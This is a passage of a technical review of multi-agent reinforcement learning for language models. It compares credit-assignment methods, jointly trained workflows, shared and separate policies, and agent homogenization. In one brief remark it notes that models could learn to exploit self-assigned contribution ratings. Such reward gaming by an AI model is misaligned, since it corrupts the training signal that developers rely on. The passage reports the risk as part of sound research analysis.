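With GRPO as the training method, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a group reward on MATH500, which is 5 to 11 more problems out of 500. Results on other tests were mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on AMC23 fell from 57.5 to 45.0 percent, a drop of five problems out of 40. CCPO also uses extra computation for the solo answers, and Li and colleagues did not give the group-reward team the same amount. They ran each experiment once and caution against reading much into small differences.

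They also tested the trained teams without the thinker. Accuracy fell from 61.0 to 56.4 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 77.6 to 76.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.4 to 52.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger solvers therefore gained little from the thinker, even after training designed to make it useful.

Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, a method that replaces the solo answers with ratings. After each rollout, each role rates its own contribution and its partner's. The role with the larger share of the ratings gets a slightly higher reward when the answer is right and a slightly lower one when it is wrong. When the thinker and solver were different models, SEPO did best on MATH500 and AMC23, while CCPO did best on AIME25 and on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Li and colleagues warn that the models could learn to exploit the ratings, since the ratings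 come from the models being trained.

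## What each role learns: a comparison of 36 trained workflows

AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS were each tested on a few of their designers' own workflows, so it is hard to tell which kinds of team benefit from joint training. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept one training rule and varied the workflow, task, model size and weight sharing. They also graded each role's output separately to find out what that role had learned. In most cases, a model trained alone and then placed in the same workflow did at least as well as the jointly trained team.

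### Three workflows and two baselines

In the evaluator workflow, a generator answers a problem, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with comments. The generator gets up to three attempts in mathematics and two in coding. In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes the final one. In the orchestrator workflow, an orchestrator directs up to three workers, and a synthesizer combines their results.

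Zeng and colleagues trained each workflow on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with shared or separate policies, for a total of 36 combinations. The group reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares eight rollouts per problem and computes a separate baseline for each role, as Dr. MAS does. Training changes only weights added to the model. Even with separate policies, the three voters share one set of these weights, and the workers share another.

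The researchers ran each combination once and reported its best checkpoint from the first 300 training steps. They chose that checkpoint using the same problems they scored it on. Differences of a point or two could therefore be due to chance. The runs had the same nominal number of training steps but differed in the amount of text and computation they used.

For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone and tested it in two ways. In one test, it answered each problem once. In the other, copies of it filled every role in the workflow, although it had never been trained as an aggregator or evaluator. The second test separates the effect of training the roles together from the effect of the workflow.

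The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone solved 49.9 percent of the mathematics problems with one response to each. The table gives the workflows' accuracy in percent.

| Workflow | Untrained | Shared policy | Separate policies | Singly trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 27 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Voters and aggregator | 28 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
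| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 34 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

All three workflows improved greatly with training, but only the generator and evaluator with separate policies clearly beat copies of a model that was trained only to answer problems by itself and then placed in the same roles. The orchestrator team scored 3 points lower than those copies.

Most of the other combinations gave similar results. By the paper's significance tests, the jointly trained team beat the singly trained model in the same workflow in six of the 36 cases, lost in 21, and showed no clear difference in nine. Five of the six wins came from the evaluator workflow with separate policies, and the sixth came from its shared-policy version on code, with the smallest model. With the largest model on code, however, the evaluator workflow with separate policies scored 30.3 percent, while the singly trained model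 in the same roles scored 39.3 percent. That run ended early, after 160 steps.

The limit of 300 steps also favours some of the teams. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone kept improving on mathematics and reached 53.9 percent at step 390, while the generator and evaluator stopped improving after step 260. Comparing the best result of each full run would cut the team's lead over a single response from nearly 8 points to less than 4. AT-GRPO's much larger gains came from planning tasks in which one agent could run code, but the teams compared here had no tools.

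### The aggregator learns to follow the majority

Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator did 2.4 points worse than a program that picks the most common answer. Late in training with separate policies, it did 0.5 points better. When two voters were right and one was wrong, or the reverse, it sided with the two in 73 percent of cases before training and 89 percent afterwards. When two voters shared a wrong answer, it almost never chose the third voter's right one. The largest aggregator learned somewhat more and beat the same program by 3.1 points.

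A program can count votes without any training. When Zeng and colleagues sampled three responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone and took the most common answer, accuracy was 57.8 percent, about 7 points above the trained voting team. This vote also beat the trained voting teams at the other two sizes, whether their policies were shared or separate.

The trained team loses because its voters are weaker. Across the checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues examined, voters trained in a team were on average 9.7 points less accurate on mathematics than a model trained alone for a similar number of steps. The group reward is partly responsible, because when two voters are right, the third usually earns a reward of 1 whatever it wrote. About a quarter of the rewarded voter outputs on mathematics were wrong, as were more than a third of the rewarded worker outputs.

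In a control run, Zeng and colleagues retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, this time rewarding each voter for its own answer and only the aggregator for the final one. The team's best accuracy rose from 50.9 to 56.0 percent. This method suits voters because each attempts the whole problem, but there is no answer key for grading an orchestrator's instructions.

The synthesizer often replied with just an answer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter team with separate policies, 536 of 538 such replies gave the workers' most common answer. The synthesizer also learned to solve problems that the workers had left unfinished. By the end of the run, workers hit the length limit in 64 percent of their outputs, and in 14 percent of episodes the synthesizer gave a right answer that no worker had reached.

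### The evaluator checks whether an answer is finished

The 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator learned something simpler than improving answers by finding their mistakes, which is what critics trained to advise a generator try to do. The table shows how many first answers it sent back before training and at the last checkpoint that Zeng and colleagues examined for the version with separate policies.

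| Generator's first answer | Sent back before training | Sent back after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unfinished | 0 of 49 | 683 of 756 |
| Wrong but finished | 22 of 987 | 2 of 99 |
| Right and finished | 0 of 376 | 0 of 550 |

The untrained evaluator approved nearly everything. After training, it still approved nearly every finished answer, right or wrong, but it sent back 90 percent of the wrong answers that the 5,120-token limit on each attempt had cut off. Sending these back is useful because an unfinished solution has no answer to grade, and another attempt lets the generator continue.

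The generator adapted to this. It ran into the limit on 3 percent of its first attempts before training and on 58 percent at the team's best checkpoint. When the generator solved a problem, it usually completed its work in later turns, so its unfinished drafts don't necessarily indicate a lazy agent. Of the 808 first attempts that were wrong and unfinished, 293 led to a right final answer, compared with none of the 67 that were wrong but finished. The team had learned to write longer solutions over several turns, but it rarely corrected a mistake in a finished solution.

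With the smallest models, the evaluator also took over much of the solving. At the best checkpoint, the team corrected a wrong first attempt in 408 episodes, and in 344 of them the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did. With the largest models, this happened in only 34 of 503 such episodes. An evaluator's comments can therefore raise the team's accuracy without containing any criticism.

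### What simpler methods recover

If the trained evaluator mainly tells the generator to continue, a program could do the same. Zeng and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that sends the generator a standard message to continue whenever the limit cuts off its answer, for up to three attempts in total. They tested the rule on the singly trained model and on the generator from the trained team. The results divide the team's lead over a single response into three parts, shown here in percentage points for mathematics with separate policies.

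| Change | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the singly trained model continue unfinished answers | +1.9 | +6.0 | +6.7 |
| Replace it with the team's generator | +1.1 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Replace the fixed rule with the trained evaluator | +5.2 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 |

At the two larger sizes, the fixed rule alone recovers more than three-quarters of the team's gain. The trained evaluator makes no significant difference at these sizes (−2.8 and +0.3). The clearest benefit of joint training is the 4.5 points from the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, which learned to use its later turns better than the singly trained model did. The smallest evaluator helped significantly, probably because it often supplied the answer.

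Raising the length limit works about as well as the retries. The next table compares the compute and accuracy of several methods on mathematics, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. All the single-model methods use the same model, which was trained on its own.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One response, limit of 5,120 tokens | 49.9% | 3,300 |
| One response, limit of 10,240 tokens | 57.4% | 4,000 |
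| Fixed rule for continuing | 55.9% | 4,100 |
| Vote over three responses | 57.8% | 10,000 |
| Trained generator and evaluator | 57.6% | 7,500 |
| Trained voters and aggregator | 50.9% | 10,000 |
| Trained orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 55.5% | 12,400 |

A single response with twice the usual token limit comes within 0.2 points of the best trained team and uses about half as many tokens. With the largest models, the single model scores 76.3 percent with a limit of 15,360 tokens, compared with 75.2 percent for the generator and evaluator. The team keeps a lead of about 5 points only at 0.6 billion parameters, where it writes more than three times as much. Much of the apparent benefit of collaboration came from getting around a length limit. Teams might help more on problems that need many more tokens than a model can write in one response, but the experiment didn't include any.

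### Frozen agents at equal cost

Extra computation can also make a team look better when nobody trains its weights. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) improved only the prompts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A search program repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the changes that helped. They ran the search on a single agent and on a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Both searches had the same limit on total model calls, so the team's search could make fewer attempts.

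The test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. The original agent completed 65.7 percent of 134 tasks, the improved single agent 75.4 percent, and the improved team 76.9 percent. The team completed two more tasks than the improved single agent but made 32.2 model calls per task, compared with 18.0. When the team's search could use as many attempts as the single agent's, and therefore more calls, both scored 73.9 percent.

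Dylan and colleagues attribute the team's success entirely to the executor, because the search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. They also write that these two roles never changed the executor's decision, but by their own measure the critic changed the chosen action in 41 percent of its calls. A version in which the search improved only the critic's prompt also scored 75.4 percent. The critic could apparently help, but it added little to the gains from a better executor prompt.

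This experiment doesn't update any model weights, so it can't show whether joint training is worthwhile. In Zeng and colleagues' evaluator workflow, the useful habit appeared only after the generator and evaluator had learned from the same episodes. Still, both studies support comparing a team with a single agent that has a similar budget.

### Does it help if the subtasks are independent?

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, a theoretical analysis, Su and Wu (2026) predict that teams learn most efficiently when their members have separate jobs. They model a team as K agents that each write one part of an answer, and calculate how many training samples are enough to bring the expected reward within ε of the best that the arrangement can achieve. Leaving out logarithms, the results are roughly as follows, where d is the effective number of trainable parameters in a single model and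 dᵢ is the number in agent i:

| Arrangement | Sufficient samples, in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Single model | d / ε² |
| Team, independent parts | (largest dᵢ) / ε² |
| Team, dependent parts | K² × (sum of all dᵢ) / ε² |

Suppose three agents each have a third of the single model's trainable parameters. If the quality of each agent's part depends only on that part, the team needs a third as many samples as the single model. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the team's bound on samples is nine times the single model's, because the first agent's errors can spoil the others' work.

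Su and Wu ran small experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, and the results were as expected. A team learned from fewer samples than a single model when they joined several unrelated questions into one task, but the single model did better when they split one solution into thinking and solving. That split resembles the division between a planner and a solver.

Zeng and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Their voters work independently, yet training them together brought no advantage over the singly trained model. The workflow that gained was the one with a generator and an evaluator, which depend on each other at every turn. But the voters aren't independent in Su and Wu's sense. Each voter attempts the same problem a single model would, so its job is no smaller, and the group reward depends on all the voters at once. Su and Wu assume that the reward splits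 into a score for each part, so their independent case has no credit assignment problem.

The theory also does not establish which arrangement can ultimately reach higher accuracy. A generator that may continue its answer in a second turn can solve problems that it could not solve in a single response of the same length, even if the pair needs more samples to learn how. The formulas also give only upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so a team with dependent parts may need far fewer.

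### Why short outputs dominate a shared policy

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, separate policies reached a higher best accuracy than a shared policy in 16 of the 18 pairs. The average gain was about 5 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Separate policies also learned faster in nearly every pair. One cause is how outputs of different lengths are weighted during training.

As in ReMA, the training program averages the update over the tokens in each output. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with a shared policy, a voter wrote 2,241 tokens on average and the aggregator 163, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. Zeng and colleagues found that the aggregator supplied between 76 and 90 percent of the gradient, although it writes only one of every four outputs.

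Even when every output has equal weight, longer outputs produce smaller gradients because they contain more token updates, which partly cancel out. If every token's update had the same size and an unrelated direction, the average update would be inversely proportional to the square root of the output's length. The aggregator would then supply about 68 percent of the gradient in this team, which would explain most of the difference between an equal split and its measured share.

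Two comparisons support the explanation. When Zeng and colleagues recalculated the gradients with equal weight for every token, the aggregator's share dropped to about a quarter or less. On code, where the voters and the aggregator write outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was only 15 to 33 percent even with the usual weighting.

A shared policy therefore learns mostly from the aggregator's gradient, which trains it to follow the majority, and it improves slowly at solving math problems as a voter. With separate policies, the aggregator's gradient is just as large relative to the voters', but it changes only the aggregator's weights.

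To test whether this slows learning, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's update by the average length of its role's outputs. By step 136, the shared policy had made 90 percent of the gain that both versions achieved, which the original version took until step 281 to do. Its voters also closed 56 percent of their early gap to voters with a separate policy. So the original weighting explains much of the slow learning, but perhaps not all. The faster shared policy also developed the main weakness of separate policies.

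### Why separate policies can get worse

With separate policies, the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team's mathematics score fell from 50.9 percent at step 190 to 40.7 percent at step 300, and the 4-billion-parameter team's score fell from 68.1 to 54.9 percent. Orchestrator teams of these sizes also declined. In five of the nine mathematics pairs, the shared policy had overtaken the separate policies by the last step that both versions reached, so which arrangement looks better depends on when training stops.

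The lost accuracy came mainly from the voters and workers. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, kept rising. By step 290, the entropy of the 1.7-billion-parameter voters was 12 times its early value. Accuracy also fell on the training problems, so the models had not simply memorized them at the expense of new ones.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the number of updates was the cause. Their program updates the weights once for every 512 outputs. A training step covers 64 problems with eight rollouts each, which gives 512 aggregator outputs but 1,536 voter outputs, so the voters' weights are updated three times per step and the aggregator's once. The next table compares variants of the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team on mathematics. The last two columns count updates to the voters' weights, or to the shared weights in variants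 where the roles share them.

| Version | Best accuracy | Change by the end, in points | Updates at the best checkpoint | Updates by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 50.9% | −10.2 | 570 | 900 |
| Each voter rewarded for its own answer | 56.0% | −8.3 | 570 | 825 |
| Voters only, no aggregator | 50.2% | −7.4 | 510 | 900 |
| One update per step for the voters | 60.9% | −2.0 | 470 | 500 |
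| Shared policy | 48.6% | −0.9 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Shared policy, weighted by length | 49.2% | −14.5 | 760 | 1,200 |
| One model trained alone | 53.9% | −0.5 | 390 | 430 |

The decline also occurred when Zeng and colleagues removed the aggregator and rewarded every answer separately, so it does not require a team. When the voters' three updates were combined into one, accuracy instead kept rising until step 470, and the small drop afterwards could be due to chance.

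But that run ended after 500 updates, fewer than the original team had made when it peaked. It might have declined with more training, and Zeng and colleagues say only that fewer updates delay the decline. The model trained alone also stopped after relatively few updates. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary shared policy made 1,800 without declining, and voters trained on code made up to 900 without a clear drop. The 1.7-billion-parameter generator with separate policies declined late in training on mathematics, although it has no parallel copies.

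This control also weakens the conclusion that joint training doesn't help voters. The team with fewer updates scored 60.9 percent, compared with 57.8 for a vote over three responses from the singly trained model. However, the team had trained for longer, and a vote using the better singly trained model from step 390 might close the gap. Zeng and colleagues ran this version at only one size, so there is no full grid of results for the corrected training rule.

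### A searcher and a generator with different rewards

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) also compares shared and separate policies, but in a search team with no parallel copies of a role. A searcher gathers documents and a generator answers from them. The paper's method, DAC, lets the generator abstain if it classifies the documents as insufficient. A program checks whether they are, mainly by testing whether a document contains the right answer. The rewards are as follows.

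| Documents | Generator | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Answers wrongly | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

The searcher therefore keeps its reward when the generator misreads good documents, and the generator gets credit for recognizing a failed search. However, abstaining is easier to learn than answering, and a generator that abstains too often deprives the searcher of its reward. To discourage this, the training adds irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, so the generator practices finding the answer among them.

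With one shared Qwen3-8B model for both roles, DAC answered an average of 47.2 percent of questions correctly over seven benchmarks. Search-R1, which trains one model to search and answer, scored 45.6 percent. DAC's accuracy fell by 2.6 points without the irrelevant documents. It fell by 1.6 points when the searcher's reward depended only on the final answer, and by 2.2 points when it depended only on whether the documents were sufficient. More than half of the 2.2-point drop came from one benchmark with 125 questions, so the benefit of combining the two signals is uncertain.

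In another test, both roles used added weights, either one shared set or one set each. The shared policy was slightly more accurate early in training, but the separate policies overtook it and kept widening their lead. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, separate policies usually learned faster from the start but sometimes lost their lead later. The difference fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation of the decline, since DAC has only one searcher and one generator, but the tasks, rewards and models also differ.

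## Models that become alike, and training that keeps them different

When several agents attempt the same problem, as Zeng and colleagues' voters do, combining their answers helps most if they make different mistakes. Homogenization reduces this benefit by making agents more alike. They can become alike in their wording, reasoning methods or errors without becoming alike in all three. For example, two agents may explain the same wrong calculation in different words, or reach the same right answer by different methods.

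### Why shared errors matter most

Suppose three voters are each right on 70 percent of questions, and each question has one tempting wrong answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Other patterns of error can raise the majority's accuracy above 78.4 percent or lower it below 70 percent.

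| How the errors fall | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Never more than one voter wrong on a question | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| All three voters wrong together | 70% |
| Always exactly two voters wrong together | 55% |

More agreement is not necessarily harmful, because agents also agree more when they become more accurate. Two agents that err independently and are each right 70 percent of the time agree on 58 percent of two-choice questions. If both improve to 90 percent, they agree on 82 percent, although their errors are still independent. To detect shared errors, a researcher has to check whether agents give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, given their individual error rates.

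### Converging agents and narrowing outputs

Reinforcement learning can also make a single model's outputs less varied, which is different from making two agents converge. Suppose two agents each use algebra on a random half of the problems and trial and error on the rest. If training leads one to use only algebra and the other only trial and error, each agent's outputs become less varied, but the agents become less alike. If both settle on algebra, they have also converged.

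*End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025) describes the joint training of a search team with a rewriter that turns the question into search queries, a reranker that selects documents and an answerer. Each role's outputs became less varied during training, as measured by the overlap between different outputs in a group. The rewriter settled on two short queries, the reranker on two or three documents and the answerer on brief replies. Overlap was measured only within each role, so the result does not show that the roles became alike.

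Joint training can also make models' outputs less predictable or make the models specialize. In Zeng and colleagues' work, the voters' outputs became less predictable late in training, while their accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues' two planning agents clearly specialized, since their accuracy collapsed when they swapped roles.

Studies of agents with fixed weights provide more direct evidence of convergence. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had agents score programs, job applicants and scientific papers over several rounds. In all three applications, the agents' scores moved closer together (conformity), the average score moved towards an end of the scale (polarization), and the average changed less from one round to the next (inertia).

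These measures can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct judgment. If four reviewers first score a safe program 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5, and then all score it 5, they show conformity and polarization even though they are right. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also scanned the programs for security flaws. Teams of agents reduced the overall rate of flaws but increased specific kinds that the reviewers tended to overlook together. In the hiring test, an agent instructed to favour stereotypes influenced the others, which stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent.

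Group size may affect whether models converge. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), communication made the outputs of five agents more alike, but not those of three. Convergence can improve the result. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), an agent switched to a standard approach to a mathematical construction after seeing another model's, which raised the score but reduced the variety of strategies.

None of these three studies trains the agents. Researchers could test the effect of joint reinforcement learning directly by having each agent answer the same questions alone before and after training, then counting how often the agents make the same mistake.

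### Multiagent Finetuning: different data for each model

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models different by training each one on its own successful answers. They used repeated supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so their experiment is a comparison case here.

Three generators and three critics start as copies of one model. Each generator answers a question. Each critic then reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a new answer. The training questions have no answer key, so the majority answer among these final answers is treated as correct.

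Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the majority. Each critic trains on its own series of answers that end with the majority answer. These series are a chosen mix of cases where the first answer was right and cases where it was wrong. If one generator solves more problems with equations and another solves more by testing values, each trains on more examples of its own approach. The updated models then debate again to produce data for the next round.

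This procedure resembles a policy gradient with no baseline and a reward of 1 for matching the vote and 0 otherwise. Like Samanta and colleagues' consensus reward, it therefore reinforces wrong answers when the majority is wrong.

The experiments used 500 training questions and 500 test questions per task. The table shows percent accuracy on the three easiest of the five MATH levels after one round of fine-tuning. All the teams debate.

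| Base model | Untrained | One model fine-tuned for all agents | Separate generators, no trained critics | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

The full method did best with every base model, but its lead over a single fine-tuned model was only 2 to 5 points, with a standard error of about 2 points on most scores. The results over several rounds are more convincing. Between the first and fifth rounds, the Phi-3 team improved from 58.8 to 66.0 percent and the Mistral team from 22.5 to 28.2 percent. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead fine-tuned a single model repeatedly and used it for every agent, accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell.

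Differences among the generators can't explain the whole gain, because separate generators without trained critics did no better than one fine-tuned model. The improvement may come partly from training different models for answering and criticizing. Testing a team with one shared generator and one shared critic would show whether models in the same role also need to differ.

### What the diversity measures capture

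Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity by how improbable one critic found the other critics' answers, and by how much the probabilities that a separate language model assigned to the agents' texts differed. They also compared the answers after converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counted how many agents disagreed with the majority. By these measures, the separate models stayed about as diverse or became more diverse, while the single fine-tuned model's answers became more alike.

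The decline for the single model shows narrowing, not convergence between agents, because all the agents in that team are copies of it. The results for separate models compare different agents, but mostly in wording and general meaning. The comparison of meanings includes only final answers that match the majority, so it provides little evidence about whether wrong answers are alike. The count of disagreements doesn't identify shared errors either, because three agents that always give the same wrong answer score the same as three that are always right.

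Variety alone was not enough to improve accuracy. Subramaniam and colleagues also sampled from the single fine-tuned model at a high temperature, which makes its answers more varied, but it remained less accurate than the separate models.

They also offer a small mathematical model of how specialization arises. Each agent has a skill level in each of three topics, and the levels add up to 1. Training an agent on its own correct answers multiplies each level by 1 plus that level, and the program then rescales the levels so they again add up to 1. Levels of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 become about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after one round. The first topic's small lead keeps growing until the agent knows only that topic.

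Subramaniam and colleagues argue that this process ensures diversity. But if three agents each settle on one of three topics at random, they all choose different topics only 22 percent of the time. Even then, a majority vote would suffer, because on every topic two agents that know nothing about it could outvote the one expert. The critics would have to recognize the expert's answer. The model therefore explains how differences can grow without explaining why they should help a vote.

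### CORY: two copies that exchange roles

CORY, the method introduced in *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model together so that either can later work alone. One copy, the pioneer, answers a question. The other, the observer, reads the question and the pioneer's answer before writing its own. Each copy's reward is the sum of the two answers' scores, and PPO updates the copies separately. The copies swap roles every five training iterations, so neither comes to depend on having a partner's answer in its prompt.

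Under the summed reward, the pioneer can earn more by writing an answer that helps the observer. But the pioneer's score is already fixed when the observer writes, so it acts only as a baseline in the observer's reward. When Ma and colleagues hid the pioneer's answer from the observer, neither copy could influence the other's score, so the summed reward only added noise, and training became less stable.

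The CORY paper trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, to complete film reviews positively. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original version. CORY scored about as well as ordinary PPO, but the PPO model drifted more than twice as far. The PPO model often wrote strings of words such as "marvelous" and "splendid" instead of sentences. CORY's completions were closer to normal sentences, although many were still ungrammatical. Training a single model with twice as many parameters did not reduce the drift.

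CORY was also more stable than PPO on GSM8K. A compressed Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with CORY, reached 18 percent accuracy when it answered each test question once. PPO's outputs collapsed at CORY's learning rate, and PPO worked best at a tenth of that rate.

Drift measures how far each copy has moved from the original model, not how much the copies differ from each other, since two models can drift equally far in the same direction or in opposite directions. The two CORY copies ended with very similar scores, which fits the aim of training each copy for both roles, but they may still have made different errors. CORY seems to prevent one model's outputs from collapsing, but its published measurements don't show whether it keeps the two copies different.

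### Training debaters into different roles

*Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes differences between models part of the training objective. The models each answer a question, then revise their answers over several rounds. Their prompts already encourage different behaviour, for example by telling one model to stick to its view and another to treat the others' answers as advice. Each model also has a role embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training.

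A mixing network combines the estimated value of each agent's action into one estimate for the team. It never lowers the team's estimate when an individual estimate rises, a constraint meant to keep each agent's learning consistent with the team's goal.

A separate part of the objective is meant to keep the agents' roles different. For each agent, a small network turns what the agent has read into a probability distribution over hidden variables. The objective favours hidden variables that are closely related to the agent's own actions and differ from those of the other agents. The printed formula adds the terms for these properties, which training should increase, to an error that training should reduce. Minimizing this sum would make the roles more alike unless the weights on those terms are negative.

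Li and colleagues report improvements on seven sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. But different hidden variables do not guarantee different errors, since two agents can represent a problem differently and still make the same arithmetic mistake. The reward may also make the agents more alike, because it measures how closely each response resembles the text of the correct answer, which gives them all the same text to imitate. A response with a wrong number might still score well if the rest of its wording is similar.

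### Sharing successes between different models

Models can also differ from the start. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes models with the same design but different weights, models of different sizes from one family, and entirely different models. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained models from different families at the same time. Each model keeps its own weights and learns mainly from its own answers, but can also use the others' results.

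Suppose a learner gives four wrong answers to a problem, while another model gives two right and two wrong. Ordinary GRPO would give the learner no training signal from its own answers. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using the other model's results.

| What the models share | Effect on the learner in this example |
|---|---|
| Answers | It trains on all eight answers, including the two right ones |
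| Rewards | It uses the overall average of 0.25 as its baseline, so its own answers become less likely |
| Verified successes | It trains on a right answer from the other model, alongside its usual update |

Sharing all the answers can destabilize training, because GRPO's update assumes that the learner wrote the text itself. The learner may assign another model's answer a very low probability, and the two models may split text into tokens differently. Sharing only rewards avoids these problems, but the learner never receives the right answer. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues got the best compromise by sharing only verified correct answers, and only when the learner had failed on a problem that another model solved.

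Learning from each other may make the models more alike without making their vote worse. If one model can solve the first six of ten problems and another the last six, both could learn to solve all ten. But if both also adopt the same method, they may fail together on new problems where it doesn't work. A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, which the other model would then copy.

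### More agents or more varied agents?

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, studied how much different agents contribute without training. They report that two diverse agents can match or outperform 16 identical ones.

To explain this, they count effective channels, the number of independent sources of useful information in the agents' outputs. If each new channel finds a share α of the missing evidence, K channels leave at most

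(1 − α)^K

of the original uncertainty about the answer. With α at 0.5, two channels leave at most 25 percent. Sixteen agents that repeat each other so much that they count as only two channels have the same limit. Yang and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the number of channels without an answer key.

They tested prompt diversity by giving agents either the same persona or different ones, using the same pool of three small models in both cases. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

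| Agents | Vote, same persona | Vote, different personas | Debate, same persona | Debate, different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| 16 | 89.7 | 92.1 | 83.3 | 88.1 |

Different personas usually helped, especially in debate. But with voting, two agents with different personas scored lower than 16 agents sharing one persona, so the main result doesn't hold for every kind of diversity. The percentages also appear to come from about 126 questions, so a gain of 3.2 points would be only four more correct answers.

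Yang and colleagues also found that a mixture of three models outperformed the average of teams that each used only one of them. A mixture can beat that average and still do worse than the best model. For example, if three models with independent errors are right 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 80 percent of the time, which is above their average of 70 percent but below the best model's 90 percent.

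Useful information in the agents' outputs also helps only if the team can identify it. When only one voter was right and two others agreed on a wrong answer, Zeng and colleagues' trained aggregator almost never chose the right one, so adding a voter unlike the others would have helped little on those questions.

Ganesh and colleagues found that mixing models did not solve the problem of shared errors, because models from different families often overlooked the same things. This is consistent with the accuracy gains that Yang and colleagues report, because different models can correct many of each other's mistakes on mathematics questions and still all miss the same security flaw in a program.

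## Training a model to direct many sub-agents: Kimi K2.5 and later systems

Most teams described so far consist of a few small models in a workflow that researchers fixed in advance. Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, organizes its own team. One copy, the orchestrator, decides during a task whether to create sub-agents, what each should do and how to combine their results. Zhang cites Moonshot's figures of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

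The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained the orchestrator while keeping the sub-agents frozen. This is not joint training, but it is a useful comparison for later systems that train both levels.

### Why the sub-agents stay frozen

The orchestrator has one tool for creating sub-agents and another for giving them tasks. The sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own context, and return their results. During training, they run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The update covers only the text that the orchestrator wrote and excludes the sub-agents' reports, as it does other tool output such as web pages.

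Moonshot says it freezes the sub-agents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. If 20 sub-agents shared a group reward, one misleading report could cause training to discourage 19 good ones. Freezing them also keeps the orchestrator's task stable while it learns. The orchestrator's own reward is still noisy, because a sub-agent can fail even with good instructions.

Other researchers have also trained only one level. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a supervisor learns with GRPO while its sub-agents keep the base model's weights. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the reverse, in which a search sub-agent learns to find documents for a frozen model that writes the answer. The sub-agent's reward is the frozen model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from a simpler search.

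### A reward with two temporary terms

Moonshot's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

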